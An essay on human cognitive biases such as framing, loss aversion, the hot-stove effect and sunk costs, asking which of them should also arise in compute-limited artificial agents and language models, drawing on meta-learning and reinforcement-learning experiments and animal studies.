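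Confused answers can look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a random value between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is far too high for the 10% lottery and too low for the 90% one. But in the disease problem people choose between two options, and careless answers would pull the results for both wordings toward 50%, so they can't explain why the majority switches.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, notes that participants who made no mistakes on the questions still showed the pattern in their average valuations of mirrors. The pattern didn't appear in the median because many of them gave exactly the right value, but about three-quarters of the errors were in the direction of prospect theory. The questions were also meant to teach, and mistakes on them fell by more than half as people went along. But random answers would also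 produce lopsided errors on this scale, so the errors can't show that people used a shortcut resembling prospect theory.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, tried to separate confusion from difficulty. In one experiment, 1,200 people made decisions in a format close to Oprea's, but chose between two options instead of stating a value. Anyone maximising the average payoff would have picked the safe option half the time. When risk was real, people picked it 76% of the time. In the riskless version, with a reminder that no risk was involved, they picked its counterpart 53% of the time. Among people who answered every comprehension question correctly, the figures were 81% and 49%. This group was therefore slightly more cautious with real risk, when it should have been less cautious if mistakes on these questions merely identified people who made little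 effort, as Oprea proposes.

This is strong evidence that people's caution with small gambles is more than a mistake in averaging. It is weaker evidence about the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, which the experiments didn't test. Noisy coding could also still contribute, because people can calculate the answer to a riskless problem but may judge a gamble by feel. In another of the experiments, 82% of participants said they had made calculations for the riskless choices, compared with 48% for the risky ones. On the other hand, Oprea acknowledges that telling people a lottery's average payoff does little to change how they value it, though it should have helped if difficulty with averaging were the whole problem.

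### The wording as a hint

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers choose their words for a reason. In an earlier study, McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full, and that listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer that it had.

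Suppose doctors give a treatment's survival rate 70% of the time when it is better than the usual treatment, but only 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise give its death rate. A patient who starts at even odds should raise the probability that the treatment is better to 64% after hearing a survival rate, and lower it to 33% after hearing a death rate. The patient is learning from the doctor's choice of wording, so this framing effect doesn't come from limited computation. The same is true of anchoring when people take the anchor as a hint. The framing effect becomes an error only when an experimenter has chosen the wording at random and the patient doesn't realise it.

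This explanation works well for descriptions of a single thing, such as beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat", which people rate differently. It is less convincing for the disease problem, because one version describes both programs by the lives saved and the other describes both by the deaths. A hint that the speaker approves would seem to favour both programs equally, unless people take the wording as advice about the certain option specifically.

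### An agent with nothing at stake

Now consider a learned agent that aims only to maximise an average payoff, with a dollar lost counting exactly as much as a dollar gained. It has no feelings about either, and nobody trained it to copy human choices. The accounts make different predictions about it:

| Source of the human pattern | What this agent should do | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
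| Human tastes for risk and loss | Show neither the human framing direction nor loss aversion | Giving it human choices to copy, or rewards that penalise losses more heavily |
| Noisy representation of amounts and probabilities | Show the human direction if it compresses numbers as people do and takes them as worded | More precise representation, or different payoffs in its experience |
| Anchoring on the certain option | Show the fourfold pattern if it starts there and has a sharply peaked prior | Considering more outcomes, or starting elsewhere |
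| Rough values combined with easy comparisons | Favour an option that clearly beats a third one | Exact values, or knowing why the third option is there |
| Wording as a hint | Respond to frames if it has learned how speakers choose their words | Learning that the wording was random |

The last row could apply to a language model even with unlimited time, because people chose the wording of most of the text it learned from. It wouldn't apply to a program that had only received payoffs as numbers.

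Loss aversion is the hardest of these biases to derive from limits on thinking. An agent that could run out of money or starve has reason to fear large losses, but that reason comes from its situation rather than its limited computation, and it doesn't justify refusing a favourable bet over $10. Loss aversion in animals would be evidence that the bias is older than humans, but it wouldn't show that limited computation is the cause, because animals can starve too. To find out whether limited computation is enough, we would need to look for loss aversion in an agent whose reward rises with a gain as much as it falls with an equal loss.

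## Which biases appear in artificial agents that never saw human judgments?

A neural network trained from scratch on computer-generated problems can't have copied its biases from people. But its designers chose the problems, the rewards and the limits on the network, so for each experiment we have to ask how much those choices determined the result.

### Learning to infer

Someone who adjusts from an anchor or imagines a few cases repeats the work for every judgment. A neural network can do most of that work in advance. Training on many problems and their outcomes changes its weights until it can get from the evidence to a belief in one quick pass. Computer scientists call this amortized inference, because the computation used to train the network once replaces the computation needed to work out each answer, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains.

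*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a biologist who has found a new insect species. The first three specimens are 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and the biologist wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose the average lengths of species follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The prediction from Bayes' rule is then 13.8 cm, which is 87% of the way from 10 cm to the sample average of 14.3 cm.

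A network can learn to give almost the same answer without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. The computer generates an imaginary species and a few insects from it, then has the network predict the length of the next insect. It adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives the actual length, and repeats this with many more species. By this measure, no method does better on average than the Bayesian prediction, so training pushes the network toward it.

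A large enough network, trained for long enough, should therefore do about as well as an ideal Bayesian on the kind of problem it trained on. If a network has a further bias, it was probably too small, undertrained, or facing an unfamiliar kind of problem.

*A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, is about networks with limited capacity. Its central idea, according to *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), a review of memory research, is that such networks have to concentrate their capacity on the problems that come up often.

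In the taxi-cab problem, a small network might be able to use either the base rate or the witness's report, but not both. If it trains on cities where 40% to 60% of the cabs are Blue and witnesses are right 90% of the time, it should use the report, because ignoring the base rate will make its answers wrong by about 4 percentage points at most. If it trains on cities where 15% or 85% of the cabs are Blue and witnesses are right 55% of the time, it should use the base rate, because ignoring the witness will make its answers wrong by less than 3 points. On the original problem, where the correct answer is 41%, a network trained the first way will answer 80%, like most people, and one trained the second way will answer 15%.

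So the same limit can make a learner neglect either base rates or evidence, depending on its experience. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in people by controlling what they practised on. People who practised with informative evidence and uninformative base rates learned to mostly ignore the base rates, and made errors when later problems had informative ones. People who practised with informative base rates and uninformative evidence made errors when the evidence was later informative. Binz and colleagues add that the trained model reproduces human biases in probabilistic reasoning.

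The choice of training problems determines what a small network neglects here, as the theory predicts. The useful finding is that people respond to the same manipulation. But a large network would also learn to ignore a number that had never mattered, so the experiment with people doesn't isolate the effect of limited capacity. Isolating it would require training on a mixture of both kinds of problem. A large network could learn to handle both, while a small one would still have to favor the more common kind. The experiment also doesn't explain why people neglect base rates in the original cab problem, unless informative evidence and uninformative base rates usually occur together in everyday life.

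In the anchoring and sampling models, an agent can reduce its bias by spending more time on a judgment. A bias from amortized inference is encoded in the network's weights, so asking the same question again gives the same error. A larger network, more varied training, or extra computation to refine the network's first answer should help.

Amortization also links errors across problems, because the network reuses the same weights and so gives correlated answers to different questions. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) cites some evidence of such correlations in people.

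*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) gives a more recent example from perception, a network that learned to estimate stimuli without a prior specified by its designers. Its estimates were biased toward the average stimulus, as people's are. We would expect this shrinkage from any good estimator with noisy evidence. The bias reversed when the network was certain, and the network's precision depended on which stimuli it had seen, as efficient coding predicts. The designers determined the average by choosing the stimuli, but they didn't program the bias toward it.

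### Charging a network for complexity

Designers can limit a network by penalizing its complexity instead of making it small. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* to find out where rules of thumb come from. Their networks repeatedly had to choose the better of two options using four numerical cues, much as someone might choose a film by its average rating, its awards and its director. Each task had its own hidden cue weights and lasted ten trials, with feedback after each, so the network had to learn the weights as it went along.

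Training minimised the sum

$$\text{prediction error} + \beta \times \text{description length}$$

The description length is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the network's connections, and $\beta$ is the penalty per bit. The penalty applies to storing a way of deciding, not to the time spent on each decision. The calculation also favored networks with few active connections. With $\beta = 0$, there is no penalty and the network approximates an ideal Bayesian.

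Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments that differed in what they could take for granted about the cues.

| What the network could rely on | What it did when complexity was costly |
|---|---|
| The cues always came in order of importance | Used only the most important cue |
| A higher value on any cue was always better | Gave all the cues equal weight |
| Neither | Gave each cue its own weight |

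Networks that had no penalty for complexity tended to use the simple rules in the first few trials, when they had little data, and then shifted to separate weights.

It makes sense that the two kinds of information lead to different rules. An agent that knows the order of importance only has to learn whether a high value on the top cue is good or bad to do fairly well. An agent that knows all the directions can add up the cues without learning anything more. Neither rule loses much accuracy. If the true weights are 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the cues are uncorrelated, and chance plays no part, using the top cue alone picks the better option 83% of the time, compared with 81% for adding up the cues with equal weight. But the errors are systematic. An agent that uses only the rating will choose a film with a slightly higher rating even when every other cue favors the alternative.

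The designers' penalty guaranteed that the networks would be simple in some way, but the environment determined which simple rule emerged. The penalty favored having few connections inside the network, not using few cues, so it didn't guarantee reliance on one cue. The same penalty led to equal weighting when the directions were known, and to no familiar rule of thumb in the environment with neither kind of information.

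The researchers then gave people the same kinds of tasks, presented as sports contests between aliens. When people knew the cues' order of importance, the one-cue rule fitted 23 of 28 participants best among the standard strategies. When they knew the cues' directions, equal weighting fitted all 24 best. When they knew neither, many did little better than chance with four cues, so the researchers used two. The penalised network then fitted 22 of 27 people best.

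Binz and colleagues inferred each person's $\beta$ from their choices, so a good fit to those choices is weaker evidence for the model. People's response times are better evidence because the model wasn't fitted to them. In all three experiments, people whose choices implied a stronger penalty on complexity answered faster.

### Good and bad surprises

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, looked for a different bias, learning more from good news than from bad. They used slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A standard model of learning in such tasks keeps an estimate $V$ of what each machine pays and revises it after each result $r$:

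$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}(r - V) & \text{if the result is better than expected} \\ \alpha^{-}(r - V) & \text{if it is worse} \end{cases}$$

If the learning rate $\alpha^{+}$ is larger than $\alpha^{-}$, the agent learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. Schubert and colleagues fitted this learning model to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early language model, and found a strong asymmetry in this direction. Because Claude had learned from human text, they also trained small networks from scratch on only choices and payoffs. They drew each machine's chance of winning at random between 0 and 1 and trained the networks to maximize reward. After freezing the weights, they fitted the same learning model to the networks' choices.

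The networks showed the same pattern as the language model and as people in earlier experiments. They learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the machine they had chosen. When their input also included what the other machine would have paid, they learned more from bad surprises about that machine. When they had no choice of machine, they learned equally from good and bad surprises.

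A short calculation shows why this could be useful. Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. If the agent keeps playing, its estimate settles on average where the upward and downward revisions balance:

$$\bar V = \frac{p\,\alpha^{+}}{p\,\alpha^{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}}$$

With $\alpha^{+} = 0.4$ and $\alpha^{-} = 0.1$, the agent estimates that machines that pay 10% and 40% of the time pay 31% and 73% of the time. Both estimates are too high, but the gap between them grows from 30 points to 42, which makes the machines harder to confuse. The asymmetry does harm when both machines are good. If they pay 60% and 90% of the time, the estimates are 86% and 97%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to less than 12.

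When the agent sees the results of both machines and reverses the two learning rates for the one it didn't choose, the gap between its estimates can become much wider. If it regularly plays a 60% machine and passes over a 40% one, it will estimate them at 86% and 14%, so a run of bad luck is unlikely to make it switch. But if it settles on the 40% machine, it will estimate that one at 73% and the better one at 27%, and will probably stay where it is.

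The designers didn't set the networks' learning rates, so they didn't build in this result directly, but they did choose the tasks. Schubert and colleagues think that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks but leave open whether it would persist in tasks where it does harm. The trained networks earned more reward than both the language model and people, so their asymmetry may not be an error if the goal is to earn the most reward. It counts as a bias only if we want accurate estimates.

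It is also possible that the networks don't update asymmetrically. The learning rates come from a model fitted to choices, and Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could produce the same pattern. For example, an agent with a habit of repeating its last choice would look as though it were ignoring losses on that machine and wins on the other. The habit would not affect what it learned from forced choices. Such an agent would match all three findings even if it updated its estimates equally after good and bad news.

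These networks provide no evidence that learners with limited computation overweight losses. They give more weight to gains than to losses, although this asymmetry is in how they learn from results, not in how they value a known loss.

### Options that never get a second chance

An agent's choices determine what it learns about. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that this can make people and organisations look averse to risk and change even if they have no such preference. This is called the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

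Suppose one option always pays $1 and another pays $4 or nothing with equal probability. The risky option pays twice as much on average, but the agent doesn't know that. It tries the risky option once, estimates the option's value as its average payoff so far, and keeps choosing it as long as that estimate is at least $1.

- Half of such agents get nothing the first time. They put the risky option's value at $0, switch to the safe one, and never see anything that would change their minds.
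- The other half get $4 and try again. A quarter of all agents now have an average of $4, and a quarter have an average of $2.

After two rounds, the agents' average estimate is $1.50, although the true value is $2. In the long run, about 54% of agents abandon the better option. The rest keep playing, and their estimates approach $2. The average across all agents ends up at about $0.95.

The agents calculate every average correctly. The bias arises because they keep trying an option they overestimate, which corrects the error, but stop trying one they underestimate. This mainly affects risky options, since an option that always gives the same reward can't have an unlucky start. As a result, most of the agents would appear to dislike risk.

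An agent can underestimate options without avoiding them completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the average estimate is too low whenever an agent collects more data on options that look good at first. A firm that has had a bad experience with graduates of one university, for instance, might hire fewer of them but not stop entirely. In Denrell's example, payoffs follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average 1, the ten later payoffs dilute them and the expected final average is about 0.17. If they average −1, the single later payoff dilutes them less and the expected final average is about −0.67. Across all possible starts, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and 59% of agents end up below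 zero.

The bias reverses if the agent gathers more data on options that seem bad. A restaurant inspector who mostly revisits places that did poorly will correct the ratings of those that were unlucky, but will leave the lucky ones overrated.

Even an ideal Bayesian can't entirely avoid the hot-stove effect. Denrell showed that Bayesian learners are right on average, because those who have seen few payoffs hold less extreme beliefs, but most still underestimate their option. In one simulation, 58% of Bayesian learners believed that their option was worse than average, though all knew that only half of options are. So the effect comes from selective experience, not limited computation, and going back to an option that did badly helps.

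Learning less from bad surprises is one way to get an agent to return to a risky option after a poor result. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of $2 for the risky option and moves it 10% of the way toward each disappointing result. It would take seven payoffs of $0 in a row to bring the estimate below $1. If the agent moved its estimate 60% of the way, one would be enough. The optimism that Schubert and colleagues found, if it is real, could therefore protect an agent from the hot-stove effect.

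Evidence for the hot stove effect in people is mixed. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, describes it as a bias against the riskier of two options that people learn about from experience. But when Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, gave people options whose payoffs changed over time, the typical participant did not become averse to risk. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, as the effect requires. But they may have returned to the risky option often enough to correct their estimates, which makes sense when a bad option may have improved.

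The only assumption the derivation needs about the agent is that it samples more of what looks good. Designers build that in whenever they reward an agent for its results while it is still learning, because the agent earns the reward by choosing the options that look best. A network that learns from a fixed set of data doesn't choose its own experience, so it doesn't have this bias.

### When the right action is too rare to be rewarded

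A related problem appeared in small language models trained without any text that people wrote for each other. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained the models on 9 million puzzle games in a made-up language of 108 tokens, all played by a scripted Bayesian player. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that a given lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice.

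After this training, the models put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the ideal figures. The designers had given the models an ideal player to copy, so this match was built in. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, the models' probabilities changed less with each failure, which the designers hadn't built in. This fits the idea behind amortized inference, that a network best handles the problems that were most common in its training, and it resembles the human tendency to revise beliefs too little.

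The researchers then trained the models further by trial and error, rewarding them for getting out of the room. The probability the models gave to the hammer fell to 10% after one failure and rose to 77% after two. These numbers are less accurate as beliefs than the earlier ones, because they are too extreme in both directions, but they lead to better choices, since the hammer is the better option once the probability that the lock has changed passes 44%. The reward depended on the models' choices, so the training did nothing to keep their probabilities accurate.

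Trial and error did not teach the models to switch tools in time when the original games showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions. None of 90 training runs learned it, and the models' already small probability of switching fell by a quarter to a half. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the actions in the more successful attempts more probable. If no attempt wins with the hammer, the comparison can't favor the hammer, while attempts that use the key still earn rewards because the key usually works.

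The designers made the switch rare on purpose, and their training method can reinforce only actions that a model already tries. In that sense they built in the failure, but many learners that depend on their own successes would face it too. The cause seems to be too little practice rather than too small a network. Models with between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters (adjustable weights) needed about the same number of successful examples, so a larger network didn't noticeably help. With four to eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

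## Which biases should be general, which human, and which peculiar to one kind of machine?

All the derivations so far come with conditions. Anchoring requires an agent that adjusts gradually from a starting number, and the conjunction fallacy requires one that draws separate small samples for each question. In the table below, "shared" therefore means we should expect the bias in any compute-bounded learned agent that works in the way described, whatever it is made of. "Human-specific" means we should expect an agent to lack the bias unless it has motives similar to ours or copied it from people.

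This section adds three biases to those already discussed. Sunk cost bias is continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it. Self-serving bias is taking credit for successes while blaming circumstances for failures. Omission bias is treating harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing.

A system trained on human text could show any of these biases, so the findings in the last column should come from agents that never saw human judgments.

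| Bias | Proposed cause | Predicted class | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Adjusting from a starting number and stopping early | Shared | More steps of adjustment don't reduce it |
| Availability | Recalling or simulating extreme cases too often | Shared | Agents trained to decide from a few simulated outcomes don't favour extreme ones |
| Conjunction fallacy | Separate small samples, pulled toward one half | Shared | Larger samples don't reduce it |
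| Base-rate neglect | Limited capacity spent on whatever mattered in training | Shared, but experience decides what the agent neglects | Small networks neglect base rates even after training in which base rates mattered most |
| Frame sensitivity | Failing to notice that two descriptions are equivalent | Shared | Limited agents answer consistently even when the rewordings are new to them |
| Human direction of framing | Tastes for risk, or compressed numbers | Human-specific, unless the agent compresses numbers as people do | Agents with exact numbers and no taste for risk shift the same way |
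| Loss aversion | Preferences, or the danger of running out | Human-specific, or common to animals | It appears in an agent that gains and loses reward symmetrically |
| Decoy effect (a worse third option changes the choice) | Rough values combined with easy comparisons | Shared | More precise values don't reduce it |
| Sunk cost | Justifying past choices, or using past spending as a reminder of their value | Uncertain | For the memory explanation: remembering the original reasons doesn't reduce it |
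| Confirmation bias | Testing where a theory predicts something; defending a belief | Shared for choosing tests, human-specific for defending beliefs | Agents with no stake in a belief still dismiss good evidence against it |
| Overconfidence | Judging from few cases; impressing others | Shared for ranges that are too narrow, human-specific for display | More cases don't widen the ranges, or agents with no audience boast |
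| Self-serving bias | Protecting self-esteem or reputation | Human-specific | It appears in an agent that gains nothing by looking good |
| Omission bias | Avoiding blame | Human-specific | It appears in an agent that nobody can blame |
| Position effects | How a network passes information along its input | Machine-specific | They are the same in networks that pass information differently |

### Why two of the biases are split

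Psychologists call several habits "confirmation bias", and one of them, testing the cases where your theory predicts a positive result, is sensible. Suppose one mushroom in ten is poisonous, and you suspect that the poisonous ones are the red ones, which also make up a tenth. If colour is irrelevant, your theory has a 90% chance of being refuted when you test a red mushroom, because it is probably harmless, but only a 10% chance when you test one of another colour. So you learn more by testing the red ones. The habit misleads you if the true rule is broader than yours. If every mushroom in the wood is poisonous, red ones will keep confirming your theory.

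Lieder and Griffiths list confirmation bias among the errors that rational models explain. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus object, in a commentary on their article, that the models cover only how people choose tests. The term usually also covers interpreting and remembering evidence in ways that favour what you already believe. For example, someone who thinks the moon landings were faked might forget everything that suggests otherwise. Replying to a different commentary, Lieder and Griffiths point to published rational models in which people's beliefs move further apart after they see the same evidence. That can happen when, for instance, one reader trusts a newspaper and another thinks it usually lies. But differences in trust don't explain why someone would forget evidence they had no reason to distrust.

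Overconfidence also takes three forms, which Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished in 2008. People can overestimate their own performance, overrate themselves compared with others, or be too sure that their answers are accurate. Shrinkage accounts for some of this. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a test, but it is hard and everyone scores 2. With only a vague impression of how they did, they might guess that they scored 3.5. They know even less about the other students, so they might guess that the average was 4.25. They then overestimate their own score while believing that they did worse than average. On an easy test, the errors reverse. Moore and Healy found this pattern in people, and any learner with vague evidence about itself and vaguer evidence about others should show it.

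Judging from a few cases can make an agent too sure of its answers. If it imagines four possible values and reports the lowest and highest as its range, the true value will fall inside that range only 60% of the time, even if the agent samples perfectly. In general, a range based on $N$ samples contains the true value with probability $(N-1)/(N+1)$. An agent that treats its range as nearly certain is therefore overconfident, but less so with more samples. This argument doesn't explain why someone trying to impress an employer would exaggerate their ability.

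### Explanations that need a human life

Error management, the idea that evolution favours the less harmful mistake, has been applied to more than snakes. Haselton and Nettle discuss the finding that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They argue that this is because missing a chance to reproduce was worse for ancestral men than being rejected. They also discuss people's tendency to hear approaching sounds as closer than they are, which leaves extra time to get out of the way. The explanation for men's overestimation is harder to test, because culture could teach men the same error.

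A machine trained under unequal penalties may also lean toward the mistake with the smaller penalty, but that needn't mean its beliefs are biased. If a fire detector loses 20 points for a missed fire and 1 for a false alarm, it should sound whenever the probability of fire exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Someone who treated each alarm as a statement of belief would conclude that the detector greatly overestimates the chance of fire. To check, we would need to examine its probability estimates separately from its alarms. Leaning toward the mistake with the smaller penalty is therefore general, while the particular errors in Haselton and Nettle's account are specific to humans or common to animals.

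Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion you want to be true. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while men's opinions didn't depend on how much they drank. The women who drank a lot may have doubted the article because they wanted to be healthy, but a woman who has drunk coffee for years without any problem also has some evidence that the article is wrong.

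Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran a cleaner experiment in 1992. Participants dipped a strip of paper in saliva as a supposed medical test, and the strip never changed colour. People who thought no change meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again. Checking bad news more carefully than good news can distort conclusions even if someone reads each result correctly. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, and people repeat it once after bad news and accept the second result. Then 36% of sick people will conclude they are healthy, while 4% of healthy people will conclude they are sick. Without the retest, both figures would be 20%.

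The calculation would also apply to a program that reruns an experiment only when the outcome is unfavorable. The bias is specific to humans because they have a stake in the conclusion, but designers can give an agent such a stake by rewarding it for reaching a particular answer.

The reward-trained networks may be an exception to the self-serving row. They seemed to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, but only for slot machines they had chosen themselves. In a person, we might call this flattering one's own choices. If the networks really learned more from good surprises, and weren't just repeating past choices, then maximising reward can produce part of what psychologists attribute to self-esteem.

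People may also be overconfident because it makes them more persuasive. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in 2019 by giving people an intelligence test and telling some of them that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people were more confident in their results than the rest, even before they met anyone, and confident people were more persuasive. Limited computation doesn't explain why expecting an audience would change someone's private estimate. An agent with no one to persuade has no use for this kind of overconfidence, but one trained on human approval might learn it, which would make it an inherited bias.

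Omission bias has a similar social explanation. In experiments with money by Peter DeScioli and colleagues, people were more likely to harm someone by letting a clock run out rather than by acting when a third person could punish them. But omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference for the default option, which any limited agent might have because doing nothing requires no thought. To separate the two, an experiment would have to make the harmful default take as much work as the alternative.

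In 2020 the psychologist Thomas Griffiths argued that three limits shape what is distinctive about human thinking. People have only one lifetime to learn in, they have only one brain to compute with, and they can share what they know only slowly, through speech and other signals. Human abilities such as learning from a few examples, planning with little memory and teaching through language are responses to these limits. A machine can learn from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, run on more hardware, and copy its weights directly to another machine. We should therefore expect machines to share human biases only where they share the limits that cause them. A language model has limited computation for each answer, but it needs to generalise from a few examples much less than a child does.

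### Do mice throw good time after bad?

Animal studies help show whether the sunk cost effect is peculiar to humans, because some of its proposed causes seem to require human society. According to *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, people may persist because they committed themselves publicly or want to rationalise an earlier decision. The monkeys in that study also persisted because of earlier effort, even though they had made no public commitment.

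The most closely matched comparison covers mice, rats and people. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) describes the two tasks. In Restaurant Row, a mouse or rat runs around a track with four "restaurants", each serving a different flavour of food. When it enters one, the pitch of a tone indicates how long the food will take, from 1 to 30 seconds. The countdown starts only if the animal moves into a waiting area, which it can leave at any time, losing the food. In the human version, people move between four galleries of videos and wait for a download bar to fill. Time is limited in both tasks, so waiting longer for one reward leaves less time to get others.

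Suppose an animal has 10 seconds left to wait. It has already waited 5 seconds if it accepted a 15-second offer, or 15 seconds if it accepted a 25-second offer. The remaining wait is the same, so the time already spent shouldn't matter. Yet all three species were more likely to stay the longer they had already waited. According to the original 2018 abstract, which Bownds (2018) quotes in *When persistence doesn't pay*, only time spent after accepting the offer had this effect, and time spent deciding whether to accept had none.

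*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same pattern can arise even when past waiting has no influence. For example, a mouse might be mildly hungry on half its visits, when it will wait up to 20 seconds, and very hungry on the other half, when it will wait up to 30. It accepts a 15-second offer in both states, but a 25-second offer only when very hungry. If, on one visit in five, a distraction cuts its willingness to wait by 15 seconds when 10 seconds remain, a mildly hungry mouse will leave and a very hungry one will stay. The mouse therefore stays on 90% of visits after waiting 5 seconds, and on 100% after waiting 15. It stays more often after the longer wait only because it was very hungry from the start on all of those visits. Statisticians call this attrition bias. Ott and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in the animals'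 behaviour by simulating a million trials in which willingness to wait varied randomly around 18 seconds.

Redish and colleagues replied that selection at the start can't be the whole explanation. When they made the simulated agent accept every offer, which reduced the attrition bias, the apparent sunk cost effect was just as strong. They attribute the effect to how the model's rule for quitting changes with time. But less motivated agents can still drop out during the wait, so accepting every offer doesn't remove all selection.

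They also found that the extra persistence occurred mainly in bad deals, where the remaining wait was longer than the subject would usually accept. The difference was significant in five of six data sets, all but the original human one. This suggests that sunk costs matter most when an animal is reconsidering a mistake. But the finding doesn't rule out attrition, because Ott and colleagues' model produced the same pattern when Redish and colleagues simulated it.

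A better test would hold subjects for a random time after they accepted identical offers, then give them all the same remaining wait and the option to leave. No subject could leave during the hold, so any difference afterward would come from the time already spent. The existing experiments show that the three species behave alike in this task, but not whether any of them commits the fallacy.

The sunk-cost effect also has a computational explanation. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely proposed in 2011 that past spending can be a useful reminder for someone with limited memory. Suppose a manager spends $10 million to start a promising project and $2 million to start a doubtful one. A year later, the manager has forgotten the forecasts but can still infer from the larger sum that the first project looked promising. Any agent that forgets its reasons but remembers what it spent could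 use this rule. The theory explains the effect better in long projects than in a 20-second wait for food, when the tone continuously indicates how much time is left.

### Monkeys, moulds and worms

In 2006, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos tested capuchin monkeys for loss aversion. The monkeys had learned to trade tokens for pieces of apple. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece and added another half the time. The other experimenter showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys traded with the first experimenter about 70% of the time, as if losing a piece bothered them more than gaining one pleased them.

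Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2008 that the monkeys may have been avoiding delay, because the two experimenters took different amounts of time to hand over the food. Their experiments supported this explanation. Even if capuchins are loss averse, the risk of going hungry could explain it, so their loss aversion wouldn't be evidence that limited computation causes the bias.

Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found the decoy effect even in *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that is a single cell with no neurons. They offered it foods that differed in oat content and in how brightly they were lit, and light repels the mould. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose the food they liked best much more often when a third, worse food was also available.

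*Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes how such a cell can respond to several foods at once. Its parts contract and relax rhythmically. They do this faster near food, which draws the cell's contents towards it. Neighbouring parts also influence each other's rhythm, so the response to one food can depend on what else is nearby. In the worm *C. elegans*, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traced a similar dependence to single sensory neurons, in which one smell changes the response to another.

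An effect found in people, worms and a brainless cell can't depend on human culture. It isn't universal, though, as *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which choose nests collectively, are in some situations unaffected by irrelevant options. The causes may also differ between species. In the explanation based on rough values, a worse option provides useful information, while in the worm the interference might be a side effect of how its neurons work. To support the prediction in the table, researchers would have to show that the effect weakens when the organism can judge each option more precisely.

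Some of these choices may not be errors. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal maximising its food intake can have circular preferences, because the foods in front of it are a clue to what will be available soon. If seeing a poor food suggests that good food is scarce, the animal has reason to choose differently when the poor food is there. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues find in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that circular choices can also improve people's accuracy when noise in the brain corrupts a decision.

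### Where a sentence stands in the input

Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which each token collects information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. In models that generate text, a token can collect information only from itself and the tokens before it. This gives early tokens an advantage unrelated to their meaning.

Suppose that at each layer of a transformer, every token averages itself and everything before it. In a ten-token input, the last token draws equally on all ten after one layer. After two layers, it gets 29% of its information from the first token and only 1% from itself, because the first token has spread into all the others. Real transformers learn which tokens to attend to and have connections that preserve each token's own information, so training can strengthen, weaken or reverse this bias toward early tokens.

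In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model, answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 54% when it was in the middle, and 63% when it came last.

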